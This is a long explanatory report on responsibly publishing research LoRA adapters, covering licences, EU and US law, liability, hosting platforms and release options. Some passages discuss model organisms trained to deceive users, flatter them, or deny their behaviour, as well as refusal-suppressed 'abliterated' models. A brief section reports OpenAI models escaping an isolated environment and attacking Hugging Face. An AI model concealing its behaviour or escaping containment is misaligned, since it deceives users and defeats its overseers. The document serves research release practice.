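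Because testing can fail, it also makes sense to limit the damage. Users can record the exact version they tested so that a later upload doesn't replace it unnoticed. They can also run the model without access to passwords, private files or tools that act on other systems. If the uploader has published the training data, users can inspect it and train a new adapter from it. For a small model, this may take less work than a thorough audit.

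### Research models outside research

People who publish model organisms expect other researchers to use them, but someone else might download one by mistake or choose it because of its flaw. One AuditBench repository is called *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, which means little to anyone who hasn't read the paper. If a hobbyist merged that adapter into a chat model and uploaded the result with an empty model card, the next user would have no warning. Such misuse would also be hard to trace if the hobbyist didn't say where the model came from.

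Most of AuditBench probably adds little marginal risk. For example, anyone who wants a flattering chatbot can ask an ordinary model to flatter. The training against confession adds more risk, because prompting is a less dependable way to make a model conceal what it is doing. A model trained this way could help someone deceive customers, although they could also train one themselves from the published data.

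Researchers have made different choices about what to release:

| Study | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Adapters and training data | None of the main materials |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Models and code | The filtered training data |
| Paul | Measurements of the adapters | The adapters |
| Maiwald and colleagues | A detailed description of the method | Model weights, data and code |

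Withholding files makes a study harder to check and doesn't always prevent much harm. Maiwald and colleagues withheld protein models that copied the design of ESM-2, but the original ESM-2 models are already public and were trained for more than three times as many steps. Somebody who wanted a capable protein model would have little use for the withheld ones. AI agents that write code may make withholding files even less effective. In October 2026, AISI reported testing whether such agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, and discussed what this means for attempts to control access.

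Paul had a better reason to withhold his adapters, because they changed how the model answered harmful requests. But withholding them gives only partial protection, since other people could train similar adapters from public materials.

The researcher's flattery adapter is much closer to AuditBench than to Paul's harmful adapters, and other people need it to check her result properly. She can reasonably publish it as a safetensors file, under a name that includes the flaw, such as "trained-to-agree-with-false-claims". The first line of the card should say that the adapter is for research and not for answering real questions. She should avoid uploading a merged version, because a user can switch off a separate adapter but may not realise that a merged model contains one.

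## Which licences and laws apply to someone who publishes an adapter?

When a researcher publishes an adapter, her choice of base model determines most of her legal duties, because the laws on AI developers mostly concern training runs thousands or millions of times larger than hers. For example, if she trained the adapter on one of Meta's Llama models, its name probably has to begin with "Llama". Calling it "trained-to-agree-with-false-claims" would warn users about the adapter but may breach the licence. She could choose almost any name for an adapter trained on a Qwen model with an Apache licence.

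### What the base model's licence requires

A licence gives people permission to copy, change and share something, usually on conditions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT have the fewest conditions. The researcher can modify the model, sell the result and release her own changes on different terms, as long as she passes on the licence text and copyright notices. Apache also requires her to mark the files she has changed. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT.

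Other standard licences limit what she can do with a derivative, a work based on an earlier one. A share-alike licence requires her to release it under the same licence, a non-commercial licence rules out commercial use, and a no-derivatives licence forbids her to publish a modified version.

Some companies write their own terms. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), someone who publishes a derivative has to:

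- include a copy of the agreement
- display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document
- begin the model's name with "Llama"
- follow Meta's acceptable use policy

The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's output. If the researcher used Llama to write the training answers for a Qwen adapter, that adapter's name would have to begin with "Llama" too. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* has the same rule. A Hugging Face user quoted it in the discussion *Consider renaming the model* to ask a publisher to change a model's name. If the researcher breaks the Llama 3.2 terms, Meta can end her licence, and she must then delete her copy of Llama.

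Google's terms for Gemma require anyone who publishes a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. The terms also prohibit some uses, including pornography.

Someone who publishes an adapter should check the licence of the exact model she downloads, because licences can vary within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists the licences of the models it used. The Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters have Apache licences, but the one with 3 billion has a non-commercial research licence. Gemma 2's Apache licence covers its code but not its weights.

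An open-source licence can't prohibit particular uses, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against fields of work. If a developer releases a model under Apache and publishes a separate usage policy, the licence often overrides the policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Likewise, if the researcher releases her adapter under Apache, the line in her model card saying that it is for research is only advice. To make that limit binding, she would need a licence that restricts use, and the adapter would no longer be open source.

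### Is an adapter a derivative?

Many of these conditions apply only to derivatives, and it is not settled whether an adapter file is one. Some licences specify this. The licence from Stability AI, which makes image models, defines derivative works to include low-rank adaptation models. Meta's Llama 3.2 agreement uses the term "derivative works" without defining it.

The argument against is that a LoRA file contains only A and B, and none of the numbers in W. Andrewzhu100 made a version of this argument to the developers of the image model FLUX.1-dev in *About LORA license*. The user asked whether other people could commercially use an adapter that someone had trained through the company's API, downloaded and released under a permissive licence. The user thought that such a file had nothing to do with FLUX.1-dev from a copyright perspective.

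However, training calculated every number in A and B from the behaviour of W, and the file does nothing useful without W. The Ninth Circuit's *17.15 Copyright Interests*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, describes a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an existing work. An adapter arguably adapts the model, although it doesn't reproduce it.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that a fine-tuned model is a derivative of both the original model and the fine-tuning data. The argument is more convincing for a merged model, which contains an altered copy of all the weights, than for a separate adapter. An adapter like laspebro's falls between the two because it includes complete copies of two layers.

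It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Copyright normally requires a human author, but an automated process sets the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* raises this problem, but suggests that a separate European right protecting investment in databases might cover weights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) examines the same possibility.

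If neither right applies, a developer can still enforce its licence terms as a contract against people who accepted them. A gated repository helps because it records who did. Someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to the terms, although Meta's agreement is written to bind anyone who uses or distributes Llama.

Meta's naming rule applies when someone uses Llama to create or improve an AI model that they distribute, whether or not the result is a derivative. An uploader could still argue that an adapter on its own is not an AI model.

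There is even less agreement about models trained on another model's output. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant doubted there was any global consensus. The researcher can treat her adapter as a derivative without waiting for a court to decide. She would need to give it a different name and add a few text files, which is much less trouble than a dispute with Meta.

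### How licences change from parent to child

Many uploaders seem to ignore the original terms. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models on the Hub and built family trees from the base-model tags. The tree for one of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 147 models across five generations.

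They then compared the licence tags in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The licences differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000.

To find the direction of licence changes, they ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a licence earlier in the order to one later in it. The best order fitted 84% of the changes, compared with about half if changes were random. The Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 licences came first, while Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences were in the second half. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache or MIT, neither of which bans pornographic uses. The order isn't a perfect scale from strict to permissive, since the more permissive MIT licence comes before the Llama 3.3 licence.

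Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain the pattern. An uploader in a hurry may choose the most familiar licence from a menu. Training software often drafts the model card, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Not every licence change is a breach, either. A company can release a derivative of its own model on new terms, and the parent's licence tag may have been wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) checks family trees for incompatible licences and treats conflicts as signs of risk, not proven violations. The count also misses anyone who doesn't declare a parent model, and people who deliberately break a licence have a reason not to declare one.

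Model cards also get shorter. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Some of this is harmless, because a child's card can link to its parent's. But if the missing text includes a use restriction or a warning, people who build on the child may never see it.

Even correctly tagged models and datasets often don't include the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 4.2% of models with a permissive label included the complete text, compared with 91.9% of applications. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, the human preference dataset that would suit the researcher's experiment, also lacks the full text. Its MIT label shows what Anthropic meant to allow, so using it probably carries little risk for her, but she has no licence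 text from Anthropic to pass on.

The training data's licence can add further conditions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) gives the example of a model with an MIT label whose training data has a share-alike licence. Someone who downloads a model usually can't check for this, because only 7.1% of models on the Hub declare their training datasets in their metadata. The researcher can fill in that field on her own model card and add each dataset's licence.

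Licence restrictions are also lost when people build software with the models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models on the Hub to applications on GitHub. In 35.5% of these transitions, the application had a permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Their prototype software could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so many of them may be easy to fix once someone notices them.

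Some popular models now come with conditions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models requiring attribution made up 3.0% of downloads in 2025, about 1.6 times their earlier share, and gated models made up about 3.6%. The paper also describes licences with acceptable use policies as replacing open ones, but its own table shows the share of downloads under such policies falling from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025.

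Models with no documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025, the clearest trend in that table. If a model's weights are protected, nobody has permission to copy or adapt them without a licence.

### Proving where a model came from

A developer who suspects that someone has relabelled its model needs evidence that doesn't depend on the uploader's tags. Several existing methods can show that two models are related, but most give the same score whichever came first, and the order matters in a licence dispute.

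Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, propose a way to tell parent from child with the help of a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose two people fine-tune the same parent independently. The first run changes the weights by u and the second by v. With so many weights, the two changes usually have almost nothing in common, so their cosine similarity is close to 0. (It would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction.)

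If we start from the first child instead, the change back to the parent is −u and the change to the other child is v − u. Both undo u, so they are similar. If u and v are unrelated and equally large, the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The changes therefore look least alike when measured from the parent. In real language models, Li and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02 when starting from the parent and 0.55 when starting from a child.

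In a test on 176 language models in 16 families, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions with one witness, and in 99.4% when averaging over every available witness. The correct answers came from the family links that publishers had declared on the Hub, so some of them may be wrong.

The method is less reliable when the child has changed much less than the witness, which could be a problem for adapters. It gives the wrong answer if the cosine between u and v is more than half the ratio of u's size to v's. In the *What Broke & Why* experiment, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning. If the child were a merged adapter like that and the witness were a full fine-tune, any cosine above about 0.07 would make the answer wrong.

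Li and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately defeat the method. The method compares weights position by position, so an uploader might be able to disguise a model by reordering its neurons, which can be done without changing its output. It also compares complete models, so an investigator with only an adapter file would have to load it onto several possible base models and see which it worked best on.

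Sometimes an investigator has no files and would have to recognise an adapter from the images the model generates. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers two such cases. In one, a company sells access to an adapted image model whose licence prohibits commercial use. In the other, a company claims to offer the original model but has secretly added an adapter that produces illegal content.

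A developer who uses one of these methods to prove that a model descends from its own must still show that the licence covers the derivative and that the uploader broke the licence's terms.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, also have to assess and reduce that risk.

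According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Most base models the researcher might use probably exceed this threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider under the EU AI Act only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If she doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the threshold as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

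A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²². The small DPO run estimated earlier took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so she would need nearly 4,800 times as much training to reach even the lower figure. At $12 to $36 a run, that would cost between $57,000 and $171,000.

A modifier who does exceed the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the extra training and its data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

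The rule applies only to anyone other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that if the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, however much computation the fine-tuning uses.

This test relies on computation, which is a poor measure of what an adapter changes. The Commission wants to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it assumes that such a change has occurred above the one-third threshold. But adapters that weaken a model's refusals or let it depict real people take so little training that they fall below it.

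The Commission's limit is defensible. These duties are mainly paperwork, which would do little to stop someone who publishes a harmful adapter on purpose. A much lower limit would impose that paperwork on many thousands of hobbyists and researchers whose adapters are harmless. Laws about the harm itself seem a better way to deal with harmful adapters.

### The open-source exemption and its limits

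Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The researcher isn't a provider, so she doesn't need the exemption, which matters more to the developer of her base model.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the AI Act's open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions. Meta's Llama 3.2 agreement probably doesn't meet this condition, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Models with systemic risk don't qualify under any licence.

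A developer also loses the exemption by making money from the model, for example by offering it free for research and charging businesses. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as making money too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer who requires names and email addresses for access to a gated repository could therefore lose the exemption by using them for marketing.

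The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban AI-generated intimate imagery. This ban is more relevant than the one-third rule to the deepfake adapters on sites such as Civitai, because it concerns what people generate rather than how much training they did. It is less clear how the ban will apply to an adapter file, which can't generate anything without a base model.

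### Laws in the United States

California's frontier AI law applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The total includes fine-tuning but only counts the developer's own computation, so a researcher who adapts a large base model would not have to count the operations someone else used to train it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

| | Operations | Compared with her DPO run |
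|---|---|---|
| Her DPO run | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| EU fallback for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 4,800 times |
| EU fallback for modifying a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 480,000 times |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 14 million times |

Laws on intimate images have no such threshold. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

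The Act covers images but not the tools that make them. Someone who uploads an adapter of a real person along with explicit sample images could be breaking it. If they upload only the adapter, a prosecutor would probably need a different argument, such as that they knowingly helped someone else commit the offence. The name, tags and description the uploader chose would then be important evidence.

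### Who answers for harm?

Suppose a company uses the researcher's adapter in a companion chatbot, and the chatbot encourages a customer's dangerous false belief. The customer could blame the developer of the base model, the researcher, the site that hosted the adapter or the company that ran the chatbot.

Licences determine who bears some of this risk. Meta provides Llama 3.2 without a warranty and excludes liability for damages. It also requires licensees to cover it against other people's claims arising from their use or distribution of Llama. If the customer sued Meta over the chatbot, Meta could try to make the researcher pay. The Apache licence also disclaims warranties, but it doesn't require her to cover the developer's losses unless she has offered users a warranty of her own. If a Qwen model would serve her experiment equally well, the lower legal risk is a better reason to choose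 it than the freedom to pick a name.

The customer never accepted any of these licences, so a disclaimer between Meta and the researcher doesn't settle what either owes the customer. Those obligations depend on the law where the harm occurred, which courts have had few chances to apply to adapters. The outcome would probably depend on what each party knew and what it could have prevented.

In this example, the company has the weakest defence. It chose an adapter whose name and card warned against this use, and it could have tested the chatbot before selling it. The researcher's defence is strong as long as her warning is clear. It would be weaker if she had called the file "friendly-assistant" and left the card empty. The base model's developer didn't cause the flattery and may not know the adapter exists. The host could remove the file after a complaint, but not copies people had already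 downloaded.

When an adapter depicts a real person, its author bears more of the blame for sexual images made with it. The person who generates and shares such an image is still the most directly responsible, but the author chose the subject, collected the photographs and may have used tags that advertise the purpose. A warning on the model card would be a poor excuse if the adapter has no plausible harmless use.

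Responsibility gets harder to assign as people build on each other's files. A hobbyist who merges the flattery adapter into a chat model and drops the warning should bear more of the blame than the researcher. But it may be hard to prove that the hobbyist used the adapter, because methods such as Witness Overlap can't yet recover which models went into a merge.

Governments could avoid some of these problems by restricting the release of base weights. Such a rule would apply to a few companies that are easy to find, and it would take effect before anyone could copy the weights. This timing is the strongest argument for the rule, because governments can't enforce a later one on every derivative once the weights are public. But the rule would also end experiments like the researcher's on any model it covered, and it would prevent thousands of harmless adapters along with the harmful ones.

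Rules aimed at harmful derivatives would not restrict her work, but authorities would have to find and pursue many more people. Thousands of people uploaded the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, although pursuing the most prolific uploaders could remove many adapters with relatively few cases.

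## What can the hosting platform control, and what follows from relying on one?

A hosting site can take down an adapter without finding the person who made it, so Hugging Face and Civitai can act against a harmful file much faster than a court. But this also means one company can interrupt an honest experiment by removing a model that others need to repeat it.

### Rules and reports

Hugging Face bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face also bans malicious code and the manipulation of likes, according to the site's *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". If people could use an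 adapter to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, the uploader has to reduce that risk before uploading it.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the platform's rules are based on consent, both to what visitors see and to how content represents people. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company can also restrict content that isn't on its list when developments in AI create new risks. A researcher therefore can't be certain from the list alone that an unusual model organism will be allowed to stay on the platform.

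Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page, giving an ethical, legal or technical reason. Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that a report opens a public discussion. This works well for a licence dispute, since the uploader can reply and later visitors can read the exchange. But if a woman reports an adapter that reproduces her likeness, her complaint points readers to the file, so she would do better to write to the company privately.

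Hugging Face can suspend accounts as well as remove files. ConductAtlas notes that the platform's policy sets no notice period or deadline for answering complaints, although EU law entitles users there to a statement of reasons. A suspension could take all of a researcher's adapters, datasets and demos offline, including ones that nobody complained about.

### How Hugging Face has used its tools

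In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. It was a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from one of the most abusive boards on the forum 4chan, and he had also used it to run bots that posted there. After researchers objected, Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

A more recent case shows that removal can be uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has suppressed the model's refusals. Many of these were still there in November. If Hugging Face acts mainly on how uploaders advertise their models, an uploader can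 keep similar weights online by writing a more neutral description.

Deleting all 6,500 would probably reduce the risk less than you might expect from so large a number, because AISI found that the safeguards of leading open models did little to impede its cyber tests even when intact. Researchers also need models without refusals to study how refusals work.

File scanning has the narrower purpose of catching harmful code. In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on the Hub with malicious pickle files that the site's scanner had missed. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved the scanner. This is a good reason to prefer safetensors files even on a site that scans every file.

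Labels and search ranking leave the files in place. If an uploader tags a repository "not for all audiences", visitors see a warning before its contents. The Hub's lists put trending models first, so a change in the ranking could hide a model from people who browse. That would do little harm to a replication, because a paper can link directly to the adapter. But outsiders would struggle to prove that a site had lowered a model's ranking, though they could easily see that a page was gone.

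### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed adapters that depict them until May 2025. That month, its card payment processor stopped serving it because of its explicit AI-generated content. In the same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies.

The card processor had no authority over the files, but it could pressure Civitai, which earns money by selling credits for generating images and, like most sites, needs card payments. This kind of pressure works quickly, and a payment company doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear from the people whose work disappears.

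The ban covered the "Celebrity" adapters that the Oxford team had counted a few months earlier. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the 34,439 in the Oxford count. The share that survived must be higher, because many people had private copies and others could have posted theirs elsewhere.

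Even so, the ban may have reduced the harm, because copies are harder to find outside a large, searchable celebrity category. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards.

### What a host can't do

A host can't recall copies of a model that users have already downloaded. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft withdrew its model WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it, because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then users had downloaded the weights, and they soon uploaded them again, as the Apache licence allowed.

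Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy of a removed file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. But merging the adapter into a model or saving it at a different precision changes the hash.

A host also cannot reliably judge an adapter's behaviour from its file. A scan can show that the file contains no code, but Paul's attempt to classify adapters by their matrices missed an entire group of altered adapters. The host would have to load each adapter onto its base model and test the model's responses.

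Testing how each new model behaves might be inexpensive if the models are small. The Hub gained about 530,000 public models between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. Ten minutes of processor time for each would take about 417 hours a day and cost about $830 at $2 an hour. Such a test could catch a model that insults everyone, but it would usually miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

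False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, someone would have to review 25 of them every day. An automated audit could have a far higher false-alarm rate, since the auditor that directly questioned untrained Llama reported a nonexistent hidden behaviour 92% of the time.

### How to release a risky research adapter

The flattery adapter is safe enough to publish openly. Suppose the researcher's next adapter makes a model encourage users' delusions and deny doing so when asked. Other people need some access to the adapter to check her result, but if she publishes it openly, a stranger could put it into a companion chatbot.

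| Release | Cost to replication | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | Accidental use, if the name and card are clear | AuditBench |
| Gated, with a stated purpose | Delay, or no access if the owner stops replying | Casual downloads and automatic reuse | WildChat's toxic conversations |
| Shared on request | The owner chooses who checks the work | Use by strangers, until someone leaks it | Meta's first LLaMA |
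| Recipe only | Retraining, which gives a slightly different model | Use by people who won't train their own | Stanford's Alpaca |
| Results only | Rebuilding the experiment from a description | Most direct reuse | Anthropic's hidden-objective model |

The owner of a gated repository on Hugging Face sees each applicant's username and email address, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Ai2 publishes most of WildChat openly but asks people to justify a request for the version with toxic conversations. Applicants can lie about their purpose, but a gate still stops people who won't bother to apply and software that downloads models automatically.

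Sharing weights on request gives the owner more control, but only until someone leaks them. In February 2023, Meta offered the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download.

Withholding the weights prevents little if the recipe is public and training is cheap. In March 2023, a Stanford team released the data and code for Alpaca, a chat model based on LLaMA, without its weights. Within days, outsiders had used them to train and publish an adapter that worked much like Alpaca. The small DPO run estimated earlier would cost $12 to $36, which wouldn't deter anyone determined.

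Publishing only results hinders replication most. The Llama version of Anthropic's hidden-objective model proved harder to audit than the original, but outsiders can't test whether the base model or the training caused the difference because they don't have the original's weights.

For the delusion adapter, gating access and approving each request individually seems the best compromise. The researcher should also let a colleague approve requests, so that the adapter stays available when she changes jobs. She can openly publish the control adapter, the test prompts and every answer. She should also publish the gated file's hash, so that anyone who gets the file later can confirm it is the one she measured.

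An adapter that removed refusals from a very capable model would call for more caution. Its developer could give it to one independent team and let that team publish its own results.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

All of these choices depend on the host keeping its current rules and services. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, whose processors train most large AI models, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion of that will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees.

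As of 4 December, the deal still needed clearance from regulators. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia has made four main promises about the Hub: it will stay open to the whole industry, people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, other companies' chips will still work with it, and nobody will have to use Nvidia's processors. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page on a small site that tracks such commitments, notes that the first three appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The fourth comes only from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

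Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to the job on 1 December, so a promise that depends on him personally may not be worth much. Between those dates, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

Critics mostly expect Nvidia to favour its own chips subtly rather than ban rival ones. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises a column by Tobias Mann of The Register, who argues that Nvidia could favour its own products through better documentation, earlier compatibility, greater visibility or subsidised computing. Every file would remain available, but the standard training software might work badly on a researcher's AMD processor. Rival chipmakers may also become less willing to rely on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express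 (2026).

The main reply is that favouritism would destroy what Nvidia is paying for. Observer's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face Deal Is a Bid for A.I.’s Next Control Point* (2026) argues that developers would have stronger reasons to leave if the Hub became a sales channel for Nvidia's hardware. It compares the deal with Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, which stayed open to competing clouds. This is a good reason to expect that Nvidia won't block its rivals openly, but it is less reassuring about the small advantages Mann describes, because few developers would notice them or leave over them.

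The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm its rivals. This account comes from two unnamed people cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report carried by NDTV. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may lead to nothing. The Indian Express considers clearance in Europe more doubtful.

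For someone repeating an alignment experiment, a US government restriction on open models could matter more than who owns Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes fears that the government will impose one, partly because Chinese models now rival American ones. Many published adapters need a Qwen model, so a rule against hosting Chinese weights would stop people from running those adapters with files from the Hub. Huang and Delangue both signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open models.

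### The July 2026 attack

According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated environment and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after a commercial model refused to help. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, makes the much stronger claim that the model rescued the site. Either way, a defender who holds a model's weights doesn't depend on another company's refusal policy in an emergency.

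The attack is also a reason to be careful with private repositories. If an adapter is too harmful to publish, the researcher shouldn't store it unencrypted on a public hosting site, because one intrusion or wrong setting could release it. For public files, the greater worry is that an intruder might change them. She can check for that by comparing each download with a hash she recorded elsewhere.

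### When a base model or dataset disappears

After the Nvidia announcement, some bloggers urged people to download models before Hugging Face shut down. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!", according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*. A buyer paying $12.93 billion has little reason to close the site. Individual repositories disappear much more often, and losing one can be enough to stop a replication.

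In August 2024, Runway deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base model for many image adapters. Programs that downloaded the model from that address stopped working. Other users had copies, and a mirror soon appeared on the Hub under another name, so most people only had to change one line of code. A rarely downloaded model might have had no surviving copy.

If the base model is gone, its adapters can't run. A replicator can look for a copy on another site and compare its hash with the one in the original paper, because a file's hash is the same everywhere, unlike the Hub's version identifier. The bloggers also recommended saving 4-bit copies, which take up less space, but a replicator needs a copy at the precision used in the original experiment. Training a new adapter on a different base model would test whether the finding generalises, not whether the original result was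 correct.

If the dataset is lost, the finished adapter still works, but nobody can train a control on the same preference pairs with some of the labels swapped.

Sometimes a dataset should be withdrawn. In December 2023, the non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Experiments on the new version can't exactly replicate those on the old one, but nobody should restore the old one for that purpose.

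The researcher has several places to keep a second copy:

- ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, has many of the same base models as the Hub, including Qwen.
- Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, normally accepts up to 50 GB per record and gives each record a permanent identifier.
- The Internet Archive stores some older models and datasets that people have uploaded.
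- Her own drive costs little and doesn't depend on any site.

Some mirrors only relay files from the Hub, so they might fail when the Hub does. Hugging Face can assign a permanent identifier to a repository, which makes it harder for the owner to delete the repository by accident but doesn't protect it if the site fails.

Her 8-billion-parameter base model takes up 16 GB and her rank-16 adapter about 84 MB, so both fit in one Zenodo record with the preference pairs, code and answers. If the base is a Qwen model with an Apache licence, she may redistribute it. Llama 70B, at about 141 GB, is too large for a standard record, and an archived copy would have to include Meta's licence agreement.

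Before relying on the archive, she should copy it to a clean computer, disconnect the internet and run the whole comparison. Many programs download a tokenizer or configuration file from the Hub without the user noticing, so she would learn which files are missing while she can still get them.
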